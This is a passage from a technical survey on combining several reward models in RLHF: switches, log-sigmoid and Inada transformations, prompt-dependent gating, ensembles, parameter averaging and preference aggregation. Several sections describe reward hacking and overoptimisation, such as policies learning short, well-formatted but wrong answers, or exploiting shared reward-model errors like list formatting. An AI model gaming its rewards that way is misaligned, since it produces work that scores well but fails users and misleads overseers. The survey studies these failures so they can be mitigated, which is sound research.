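| Test comparisons | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
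| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness, one response significantly better | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety, all pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Safety, one response significantly better | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Each model did best on its own subject, which Meta took as support for separation. But the helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model on safety, while the safety model was seven points behind on helpfulness. One possible reason is that the helpfulness model's data was more mixed, which would be an argument for pooling. Meta compared its two models with outside ones, including GPT-4, but not with a single model trained on all the same data, so we can't tell from these numbers whether separation works better than pooling.

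To combine the scores, Meta used a switch. Both scores lie between 0 and 1:

R(x, y) = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

R(x, y) = helpfulness score, otherwise

On an untagged prompt, then, the safety score has no effect unless it falls below the threshold, in which case it is the only score used. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe (the precision), and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses (the recall). The other 45% would be scored on helpfulness alone if their prompts were untagged.

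The precision would probably be lower on ordinary prompts, where unsafe responses are rarer. In Meta's safety data, about 44% of responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe responses. If the error rates were the same on prompts where only 1% of responses are unsafe, about nine in ten flagged responses would be safe. The error rates may well be lower on easy prompts, but Meta's two figures don't show whether they are.

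To prepare the score for reinforcement learning, Meta first applies the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which turns a score between 0 and 1 back into an unbounded one. It then whitens the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which Meta found important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty. Because whitening comes after the switch between the two models, it doesn't put their scores on a common scale.

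The reward jumps where the rule switches from one score to the other. For a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9, a safety score of 0.14 gives a reward before whitening of logit(0.14), or about −1.8, while a safety score of 0.16 gives logit(0.9), or about 2.2. A change of 0.02 in the safety score, far smaller than the safety model's likely error, moves the reward by four points. When the response is unhelpful, the same improvement in safety lowers the reward, from −1.8 to −2.9 for a helpfulness score of 0.05.

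Prompt offsets also affect this rule. An offset of minus one on the logit scale lowers a safety score from 0.3 to 0.14, which is enough to make the rule switch from one reward model's score to the other's.

### Asking for responses that are good in every respect

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, who pointed out the problem with offsets, derived a smoother rule from a definition of what training should achieve. Let G be the event that a response is good. The goal is a policy that produces responses as the reference policy would, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · P(G | x, y). An exponent of 1/β controls how strongly goodness counts:

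π_target(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(G | x, y)^(1/β)

Training on a reward u reweights the reference policy by exp(u(x, y)/β), so the two match if u = log P(G | x, y).

It remains to define "good". Wang, Nagpal and colleagues count a response as good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score. The reward to train on is therefore

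u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The centred log-sigmoid transformation replaces a response's score r with u = log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The subtraction removes any offset that the prompt adds to both scores. When r is well below r_ref, u rises by about one point for each point of r. Above r_ref, u levels off towards zero. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by about 1.01.

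With several reward models, the goal becomes a response that is good on every property. If the judgments are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ,ref(x))

In an example from the paper, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, and another beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% of the time on the other. The raw scores, relative to the references, sum to 4.4 for both the balanced response (2.2 + 2.2) and the lopsided one (−0.2 + 4.6), so training on the plain sum changes the probability of generating each response by the same factor. After the transformation, the factor for the balanced response is about 1.8 times as large as the factor for the lopsided one, from (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.99).

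The independence assumption is that, for a fixed prompt and response, knowing the judgment on one property doesn't help predict the judgment on another. Helpfulness and harmlessness may still be related across responses. The assumption could fail if, for example, both groups of annotators react to the same confident tone. In the example, this would hardly matter. Whatever the dependence, the balanced response is good on both properties between 80% and 90% of the time and the lopsided one between 44% and 45%, so the ratio stays between 1.8 and 2.05. Dependence matters much more for middling responses. A response with a 50% chance of being good on each property could be good on both anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time.

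To test the rule, the team trained small helpfulness and harmlessness reward models on Anthropic's data and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It was already ahead when the policy had moved only a little from its starting point. There is little overoptimisation at that stage, so the early gain probably came from requiring both properties. After more training, the raw sum's success rate fell and the gap became large.

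In separate runs that each used one reward, policies trained on the transformed score also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting everything as a list or telling people to consult a professional. In a test on helpfulness, both parts of the transformation were necessary. Centring alone changed nothing, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw score.

The measure of success required both properties, which favoured the rule because the transformed sum was designed to produce both. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share their mistakes.

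Reference scores replace weights as the way to balance the two properties. If one property has a low reference score, its reward flattens early and training concentrates on the other. When the reference was a canned refusal, the team could score the refusal itself, but for helpfulness they had to sample 64 responses per prompt and train a model to predict the spread of scores. That prediction can also be wrong on an unfamiliar prompt.

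### Penalising low scores more heavily

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from economics instead of probability. The Inada conditions describe a utility function for which the first bit of a good is worth an enormous amount and each further bit is worth less. Their Inada-inspired transformation has a threshold τ, a slope b for scores below it and a curvature γ for scores above it:

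T(r) = b · (r − τ), if r ≤ τ

T(r) = ((r − τ + 1)^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), if r > τ

When γ = 1, the second line becomes log(r − τ + 1). If b = 2 and τ = 0 as well, a score of −3 becomes −6 and a score of 3 becomes about 1.4.

The experiment used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, as the policy and as the starting point for both reward models. The team transformed only the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score. A larger Gemma model then compared the resulting policy with one trained on the sum of the two raw scores. Excluding ties, it judged the new policy more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, and counting each as half a win lowers the 75% to 61%.

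Most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper slope below the threshold. With b = 2 but no curvature, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, almost the same on average as with both features. With curvature but b = 1, the policy became evasive and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties. The plain sum weighted both scores equally, and the experiment didn't include a sum with twice the weight on harmlessness, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires a nonlinear rule.

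The two teams disagree about the threshold. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider one fixed value per reward more scalable than a reference for every prompt. But a fixed value leaves the prompt offset in place, and a fixed reference of zero hurt results in a test by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. The formulas and reward models differ, so both results can be right. Still, a fixed threshold is harder to defend on prompts where nobody has checked what a score of zero means.

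### Weights that depend on the prompt

None of these rules uses the prompt to decide how much each goal should count, apart from Meta's tag. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, learn the weights instead. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts ratings for 19 attributes, such as correctness, safety and verbosity. A small network called a gate takes the language model's internal summary of the prompt and outputs 19 weights g₁(x), …, g₁₉(x), none negative and summing to one. The final score is

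R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · [rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ · r_verbosity(x, y)]

The subtracted term is there because most attribute scores rise with length. The team sets each λᵢ so that the corrected score is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. They then freeze everything except the gate, which they train on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

For any one prompt this is still a weighted sum, so the geometric-mixture result still holds, but the weights differ between, for example, a mathematics question and a request for poison. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its frozen language model. The largest gains were on difficult chat comparisons (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). ArmoRM also used more data, and the published comparison has no version with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain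 comes from the gate.

ArmoRM is a hybrid of pooled and separate models. Its 19 scores come from one shared language model, and its weights come from pooled comparisons, so they again depend on whose comparisons were pooled. It also loses some of the transparency that motivated separate models, because a developer can print the weights for any one prompt but has no single set to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models' internals, averages the 19 attribute directions for its overall analyses and leaves the gate out, because any single direction would be misleading.

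### When the easier reward takes over

Adding rewards together can fail even when none of them is wrong. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on mathematics problems with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to give short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Once such answers dominated the samples, few correct ones were left to reinforce.

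Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why with a simple model. Suppose a policy can either guess briefly, which always earns the brevity reward, or work through the problem, which earns the correctness reward 60% of the time. If no response earns both and the rule adds them equally, guessing earns 1 and working through the problem earns 0.6 on average. They prove that an idealised version of a common training algorithm then converges on guessing, even if the policy works through the problem most of the time at first. The proof covers every rule that treats the rewards alike and gives a higher score for one success than for none. The centred log-sigmoid sum is one of these rules when the two rewards are pass-or-fail and have equal references.

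A higher weight on correctness helps only if it is high enough for the task. With a weight of 2, working through a problem earns 1.2, which is more than guessing earns. On problems the policy solves only 40% of the time, working through them earns 0.8, which is less than guessing earns. This fits the team's finding that a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed for a model of another size.

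To fix this, they choose one reward as an anchor and give credit for the others only when a response satisfies the anchor. They choose the anchor by training briefly on each reward alone and taking the one that changes the policy least. With a brevity reward included, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained on the plain sum of the rewards. Its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

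Other developers gate the reward on metrics that must not fail. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) averages most of its metrics but sharply cuts the reward if a "bottom-line" metric such as factual consistency is near zero. *FACES* (2026), a project on emotional-support conversations, used four rules to rank the same responses to 369 prompts. Under a linear rule, 11 responses in the top quarter (2.4%) were critical failures. There were none in the top quarter under a geometric mean, a minimum or a gated rule. The comparison involved few failures, and it tested ranking without any training.

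Most of the evidence on training comes from rewards that a program can check, where a correct answer is a trustworthy anchor. With two learned reward models, it is less clear which should be the anchor, and choosing a mistaken one gives it control over the other scores.

### What happens when one model is off-distribution

A small invented example shows how much one reward model's error can affect the result under each rule. The helpfulness model correctly scores a good answer 1 and a bad answer −1. Both answers are safe, so an accurate safety model would score both 1. All references and thresholds are zero, except Meta's, which stays at 0.15. Suppose the prompt is unfamiliar to the safety model and one of its scores is off by six points. The table gives the good answer's lead over the bad one. The rules use different scales, so the sign of the lead matters more than its size.

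| Rule | No error | Bad answer overrated on safety | Good answer underrated on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Meta's switch, prompt not tagged | 2.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |
| Meta's switch, prompt tagged | 0.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Centred log-sigmoid sum | 1.0 | 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Helpfulness plus Inada-transformed safety | 2.0 | 0.6 | −8.7 |
| Gate with a weight of 0.1 on safety | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

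The plain sum passes on the whole error in both directions. The centred log-sigmoid caps the effect of overrating, so an error of any size can add at most 0.31 to the bad answer's total in this example. Under the Inada-inspired transformation, the effect of overrating grows logarithmically when γ = 1 and is capped only when γ is greater than 1. Neither transformation limits the effect of underrating, and the Inada-inspired one doubles it. This happens because they treat a low score as a veto, and a mistaken low score has the same effect as a correct one. A floor under each score would limit the damage, but training could then no longer distinguish a bad response from a terrible one.

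An unfamiliar prompt can also shift all of a model's scores by the same amount. This doesn't change the gap between answers under a weighted sum, or under the centred log-sigmoid if its reference shifts equally, but it can change the result of Meta's switch. If every safety score in the example drops by three points, both answers fall below the threshold, so the switch ignores their helpfulness scores and the good answer loses its lead.

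In the feverish toddler example, neither model scores the correct dose above the overdose, so no rule that rewards higher scores can rank the correct dose first. With references of zero, β = 1 and three responses that start out equally likely, the centred log-sigmoid reduces the ideal policy's refusal rate from 74% to 43%, but the policy still recommends the overdose slightly more often than the correct dose. Meta's switch picks the refusal if the prompt has a tag. Otherwise, it picks the overdose, because the safety score of −1 corresponds to 0.27, which is above the threshold.

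Only the gate kept the good answer ahead in every column, and it did so because the example gave the safety model a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 0.9, the good answer would trail by 5.2 when the safety model underrated it. A gate learns from comparisons which goals matter for which prompts. It can learn to lower a model's weight on prompts where that model's scores are unreliable only if the comparisons include such prompts.

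## Treating several reward models as uncertain evidence about one reward

A weighted sum, a switch or a gate uses each reward model's score as given. Another approach is to assume that every response has one right reward, which each reward model measures imperfectly. If two thermometers in a room read 15 and 25 degrees, at least one is wrong. On this view, a sharp disagreement between reward models is likewise a sign that at least one of them is wrong, and a developer should reward the response less until there is better evidence.

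Lowering uncertain scores makes sense because it counteracts overestimates, which tend to do more damage than underestimates. If a reward model scores a good response too low, the policy can often find another good one, but if it scores a bad response too high, training pushes the policy towards that response. The errors that an optimised policy ends up exploiting are therefore mostly overestimates.

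### A reward as an observation

The idea has a formal version from robotics. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that an engineer writes down as an observation about what the engineer wants. Engineers usually try a reward in a few training environments and adjust it until the robot behaves well there. The final reward is good evidence about those environments and poor evidence about others. If w* is the true reward and w̃ is the one the engineer wrote, the assumption is

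P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(κ · V(w̃, w*))

where V(w̃, w*) is the average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and κ measures how skilled the engineer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over w*.

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and tests the robot on maps without lava. A reward that penalises lava and a reward that ignores it produce the same behaviour on those maps, so the engineer has no reason from these tests to favour either. When the robot meets lava, it should be very unsure of the penalty. If it also plans for the possibility that the penalty is large, it goes around the lava, whereas a robot that maximises the reward as written drives straight through.

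A reward model's score is similarly uncertain on an unfamiliar prompt. Two safety reward models could agree on every request for poisons and weapons but differ widely on a question about a child's fever. A single precise score for that question doesn't show how little the training data determined it.

### Two rewards that conflict

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, extended this reasoning to two rewards learned in different ways. The textbook method multiplies the likelihoods. If θ is the true reward and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two estimates,

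p(θ | θ₁, θ₂) ∝ p(θ) · p(θ₁ | θ) · p(θ₂ | θ)

Multiplying the likelihoods works if the sources err independently and each likelihood correctly describes how its source can go wrong. Otherwise the result can be confident and mistaken. Suppose one source estimates a reward weight at 0 and another estimates the same weight at 10, and each likelihood assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the product is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, even though 5 is five standard errors from each estimate. The standard deviation would also be 0.71 if both estimates were 5, so the conflict does not affect the stated uncertainty.

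The paper's example is a digital assistant that books a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she usually chose cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

| Flight | Reward from her words | Reward from her habits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 |
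| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 |

Adding the rewards selects the $2 flight. That may be a fair compromise, but the sum doesn't show how weak the evidence for it is. Her words imply that an hour is worth $9 to her, and her habits imply 11 cents. Each of the four flights is best for some value in that range. The $6 flight, for example, is best if an hour is worth between $1.33 and $3. The assistant would do better to keep all four possibilities open and ask her.

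Krasheninnikov and his co-authors want a distribution over rewards that an agent can use to act, to ask questions and to avoid closing off options. They propose four desiderata:

1. One source may be wrong about price and the other about time. The distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from either source.
2. It should include all the trade-offs that lie between the two sources.
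3. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. Without this, the agent would be too unsure to do anything.
4. Behaviour that follows from one source should be about as common as behaviour that follows from the other, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

These goals conflict, because a distribution broad enough to cover many possible mistakes gives less guidance about what to do. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), favours guidance and balance. It works as follows:

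1. Draw a mixing share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours, each from an agent that optimises the first reward with probability b and the second reward otherwise.
3. Find a single reward that explains the whole set, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.
4. Repeat with new draws of b to build up a distribution.

Every reward in the distribution leads to behaviour whose average features are a mixture of those from the two original rewards. An agent that optimises any of them therefore does no worse, by the true reward, than one that optimises the worse of the two originals. However, MIRD can miss compromises. In the flight example, the price in dollars plus the hours must average about 10, and only the $1 and $9 flights reach that total, so MIRD would almost never select the $2 flight. The variant MIRD-IF adds the mixed rewards from the first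 desideratum to step 2. Two of those rewards penalise a dollar and an hour equally, and an agent that optimises either one selects the $2 flight.

The team tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. An agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and no step is reversible. The agent is also penalized for any action that makes a plausible goal harder to reach. In one test, the first reward strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. An agent using the sum of the two rewards made cake or toast. With MIRD it made dough, which kept both possible. With MIRD-IF it left the flour unused, which kept pasta possible too, because pasta would be best if the strong preference in each reward were a mistake.

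In another test, one reward gave toast a weight of 1 and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. Summing the rewards always produced toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF produced toast least often, but with them the agent sometimes did nothing.

This setting is very different from a language model. The kitchen has five features with known meanings, and every draw from the distribution requires its own run of inverse reinforcement learning. The useful lesson is that a sum discards the information that its inputs disagreed.

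### Sources that fill each other's gaps

Several sources can also reduce uncertainty. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call a data source ambiguous when different rewards would have produced the same data. Two sources are incomparable if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. They prove that combining incomparable sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone. The true reward has to fit both sources, so the combination rules out every reward that either one rules out.

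Comparisons about recipes, for instance, don't directly constrain scores for answers about poisons, or vice versa. Using both sets of comparisons constrains both sets of scores, but neither determines the prompt offset. Skalse and colleagues note that most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities, which limits what a developer can gain by combining them.

The theorem also requires unlimited data, generated by one true reward in the way the learning algorithm assumes. If crowdworkers prefer one answer and specialists prefer another, no single reward fits both datasets, and the theorem does not apply.

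### Three rules for an ensemble

Developers of language models use a cruder method than MIRD. They score each response with an ensemble, meaning several reward models whose scores they merge, and some of the merging rules lower the reward when the members disagree. For k members, the three standard rules are

Mean: R = m = (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ

Worst case: R = minᵢ rᵢ

Variance-penalised: R = m − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (rᵢ − m)²

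where λ sets the price of disagreement. Take an ensemble of ten in which eight members score a response 3 and two score it −1. The mean is 2.2, the worst case is −1, and the variance-penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 0.92. If all ten members score a bland alternative 0, the worst-case rule prefers the bland response and the other two rules don't.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

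R = −β log[(1/k) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β)]

They derive it by imagining an adversary who can shift belief towards the low scores but is penalised for the KL divergence this creates. The formula approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary weakens, and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β). Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how wrong the reward models might be. For simplicity, the paper uses the same β for the KL penalty on the policy, but the two settings have different purposes and need not be equal.

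The variance penalty can give poor results when the scores are not normally distributed. In the example, the full formula with β = 0.25 gives −0.60, but the matching variance penalty, λ = 2, gives −2.92, which is lower than any member's score. The penalty can also count high scores against a response. If eight members score a response 3 and two score it 7, the variance is the same as before, and the rule with λ = 2 gives −1.32. The rule then picks the bland response, which scores 0, even though all ten members score the other one higher.

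Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. With five members, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because such ensembles estimate the finer details of the distribution even less accurately.

### Ensembles trained on the same data

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a simulation like the one Gao, Schulman and Hilton devised. Their gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

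With best-of-n and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but using the lowest score or penalising variance did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean learns to produce responses that a few members overrate.

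Four or five ensemble members were usually enough, and they don't have to be entirely separate models. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one shared model with three output layers and took the lowest of the three scores. This performed about as well as three full reward models and used much less memory.

The design of these experiments suits the one-reward view. A single gold model supplied every label, so there was one reward to recover, and the flipped labels were random mistakes. But when people disagree, many minority labels are sincere preferences.

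Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. To vary how much the ensemble members differed, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

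Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked best. On a summarisation task using best-of-n, the largest models and the mean rule, they beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. The choice of rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This contradicts the simulation, in which cautious rules did better, and suggests that a developer gains more from diverse members than from a cautious rule.

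The team added a small penalty, η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², to the training loss to keep prompt offsets from distorting the minimum and the median. The penalty pulls the average score of each training pair towards zero.

Even the most diverse ensembles failed when their members had a shared error, meaning they all scored the same response too high or all scored it too low. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data, but roughly 50% of the model's responses after reinforcement learning against an ensemble. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The members all gave higher rewards for these changes, so no penalty on disagreement could prevent them.

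### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Running five reward models at every training step takes a lot of compute. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the models' parameters instead, which leaves one model to run. This works only if the models start from the same pretrained model, because otherwise their parameters don't correspond and the average is useless.

Parameter averaging also unexpectedly reduced the effect of wrong labels. When the team flipped 25% of the training labels, the averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong ones than an ensemble that averaged scores, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. They explain this with a simplified model, in which averaging scores gives a feature learned in a fraction p of training runs a weight of p, while averaging parameters gives it a weight of p². The weight of a feature learned in 90% of runs drops only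 from 0.9 to 0.81, while the weight of one learned in 10% of runs drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Parameter averaging therefore removes most of the quirks of a single run, including memorised mistakes.

A policy trained with six averaged reward models beat one trained with the best single model 79.4% of the time. The language model that had labelled the training data also judged the comparison, so the win rate measures how well the policy matches that model's preferences. Parameter averaging discards information about where the reward models disagree. It also requires shared pretraining, which rules out the kind of diversity that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model rewards long summaries, the average will too.

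### What later work confirmed and revised

By 2025 these methods had become standard baselines. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for example, compares its method with five-member ensembles under all three rules and with six averaged models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews the earlier experiments and repeats the finding that different pretraining helps but does not remove the failures that every member shares.

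*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that policies trained more conservatively on a fixed dataset can exploit the reward model more when they later learn from their own responses. This undermines the general assumption that more caution at one stage of training makes the next stage safer. It isn't direct evidence against taking the minimum of an ensemble, because the experiment made training more conservative by keeping the policy closer to the reference policy.

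GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy should respond to uncertainty about the reward by varying its answers. Their method samples several responses, finds the best score under each candidate reward, and averages those best scores, so the policy does well if, for each candidate, at least one response scores well. In a small test with two opposite rewards, the average reward was zero for every answer. The policy learned nothing from ordinary training, but with this method it learned to produce both kinds of answer.

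The team then trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with eight simulated judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer. Their method handled the bad judges better than training on the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The minimum struggles here because a response can match only one answer. Once two judges have different answers, every response fails with at least one of them, so every response has the same minimum score.

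A policy that varies its answers to suit different candidate rewards works well when someone can check several answers and keep the right one. But a parent who asks about a dose of paracetamol gets only one answer, and such a policy will sometimes give the wrong one.

### When the members come from different annotators

Almost all of this evidence comes from reward models trained on the same judgments. Their differences come from seeds, settings and sampling, and are errors in estimating one target. Reward models trained on different annotator pools can differ for another reason. A simple way to write the score of model i is

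rᵢ(x, y) = r(x, y) + vᵢ(x, y) + eᵢ(x, y)

where r is what the pools have in common, vᵢ is what pool i values differently, and eᵢ is error. Changing the seed changes only e. Changing the annotators changes v as well, and the variance across models then mixes the two. More data from each pool shrinks the errors, but no amount of data makes the differences in values go away.

The same scores can therefore call for opposite decisions. In the ensemble of ten, eight members scored a response 3, two scored it −1, and all ten scored the bland alternative 0. If the members are copies trained with different seeds, the two low scores may reflect a flaw that the other members failed to detect, and taking the minimum is a reasonable precaution. If each member instead accurately predicts the preferences of a different group of people, eight groups would choose the first response over the bland one 95%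 of the time, and the other two would choose the bland one 73% of the time. Taking the minimum still selects the bland response. It would do so even if nine groups scored the first response 3 and one scored it −1, so a single group can veto the other nine. Such a veto can be defensible on grounds of fairness, but a developer who adopts it to protect against estimation error has not made that argument.

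The scale of the scores can affect which group holds the veto. Suppose model H prefers response A, scoring it 3 and response B 1, while model S prefers B, scoring it 2.5 and A 1.5. The table multiplies S's scores by a positive constant, which never changes S's ranking. The letter in brackets shows which model gives the minimum score.

| S's scores multiplied by | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Selected |
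|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 (H) | 1.0 (H) | A |
| 1 | 1.5 (S) | 1.0 (H) | A |
| 0.5 | 0.75 (S) | 1.0 (H) | B |
| 0.25 | 0.375 (S) | 0.625 (S) | B |

H alone determines the result in the top row, and S alone does in the bottom row. Developers don't usually choose these scales deliberately. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a group that chooses less consistently gets a reward model with scores closer to zero, and the minimum selects those scores when the scores are positive.

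The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use for the prompt offset doesn't solve this across pools, because it sets zero near the average response in each model's own training data. If the safety data contains mostly bad answers and the helpfulness data mostly good ones, a score of zero corresponds to a different level of quality in each model.

The variance penalty has the same weakness. In the example of the feverish toddler, the rule with λ = 1 gives −1.75 for the correct dose, −2.31 for the overdose and −2.50 for the refusal. The correct dose wins only because it happens to have the smallest gap between its two scores. Adding a prompt offset of 3 to the safety scores changes the results to 2.00, 2.19 and −9.25, and the overdose wins.

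The property of parameter averaging that removes memorised mistakes could also remove minority views. Ramé and colleagues suggest averaging the parameters of reward models trained on different groups of labellers, but they did not test it. If their analysis of training runs also applied to groups, a standard held by only one group in ten would get a weight of 0.01, whereas averaging the scores would give it 0.1.

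A developer can partly separate the two kinds of disagreement by training several models on each pool. Suppose three seeds trained on crowdworkers' judgments score a response 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, and three trained on specialists' judgments score it −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8. The scores within each pool are so close that chance in training probably doesn't explain the four-point gap between the pools. The developer could then be cautious within each pool, where the models share a target, and explicitly choose how much weight to give each pool. The gap could still come from a shared error, for example if the prompt is off-distribution for all three specialist models and they err in the same way.

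## Representing groups of annotators instead of averaging them

Some researchers think the reward should preserve disagreement between annotators because it reflects real differences between people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. These customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less often. This benefits most customers slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

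Nobody in this example made a mistake, so better quality control would not help. The comparisons recorded how many customers wanted the information but not how badly they needed it.

### A voting rule that nobody chose

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what ordinary training does with such disagreement. Take one prompt with m candidate responses, and let P(a ≻ b) be the share of judgments that favour a over b. The Borda count of a response is its average share against all the candidates:

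B(a) = (1/m) Σ_b P(a ≻ b)

A response counts as winning half the time against itself. The theorem is that Bradley–Terry training scores a above b exactly when B(a) > B(b). It assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly from the candidates, a model that can give each response any score, and training that reaches the minimum of the loss. A small penalty on large scores may be needed for that minimum to occur at finite scores.

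The proof is short. Leaving out the optional penalty, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero at the minimum, which means that

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a ≻ b)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is m times its Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Training matches each response's total wins, but the model can still get individual pairs wrong. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that applies voting theory to preference data, traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

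Suppose a share p of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, and the rest rank them b, c, a. If we leave out the half point each response gets against itself, the totals are 2p for a, 2 − p for b and 1 − p for c.

| Share ranking a, b, c | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.40 | b |
| 66% | 1.32 | 1.34 | 0.34 | b |
| 67% | 1.34 | 1.33 | 0.33 | a |

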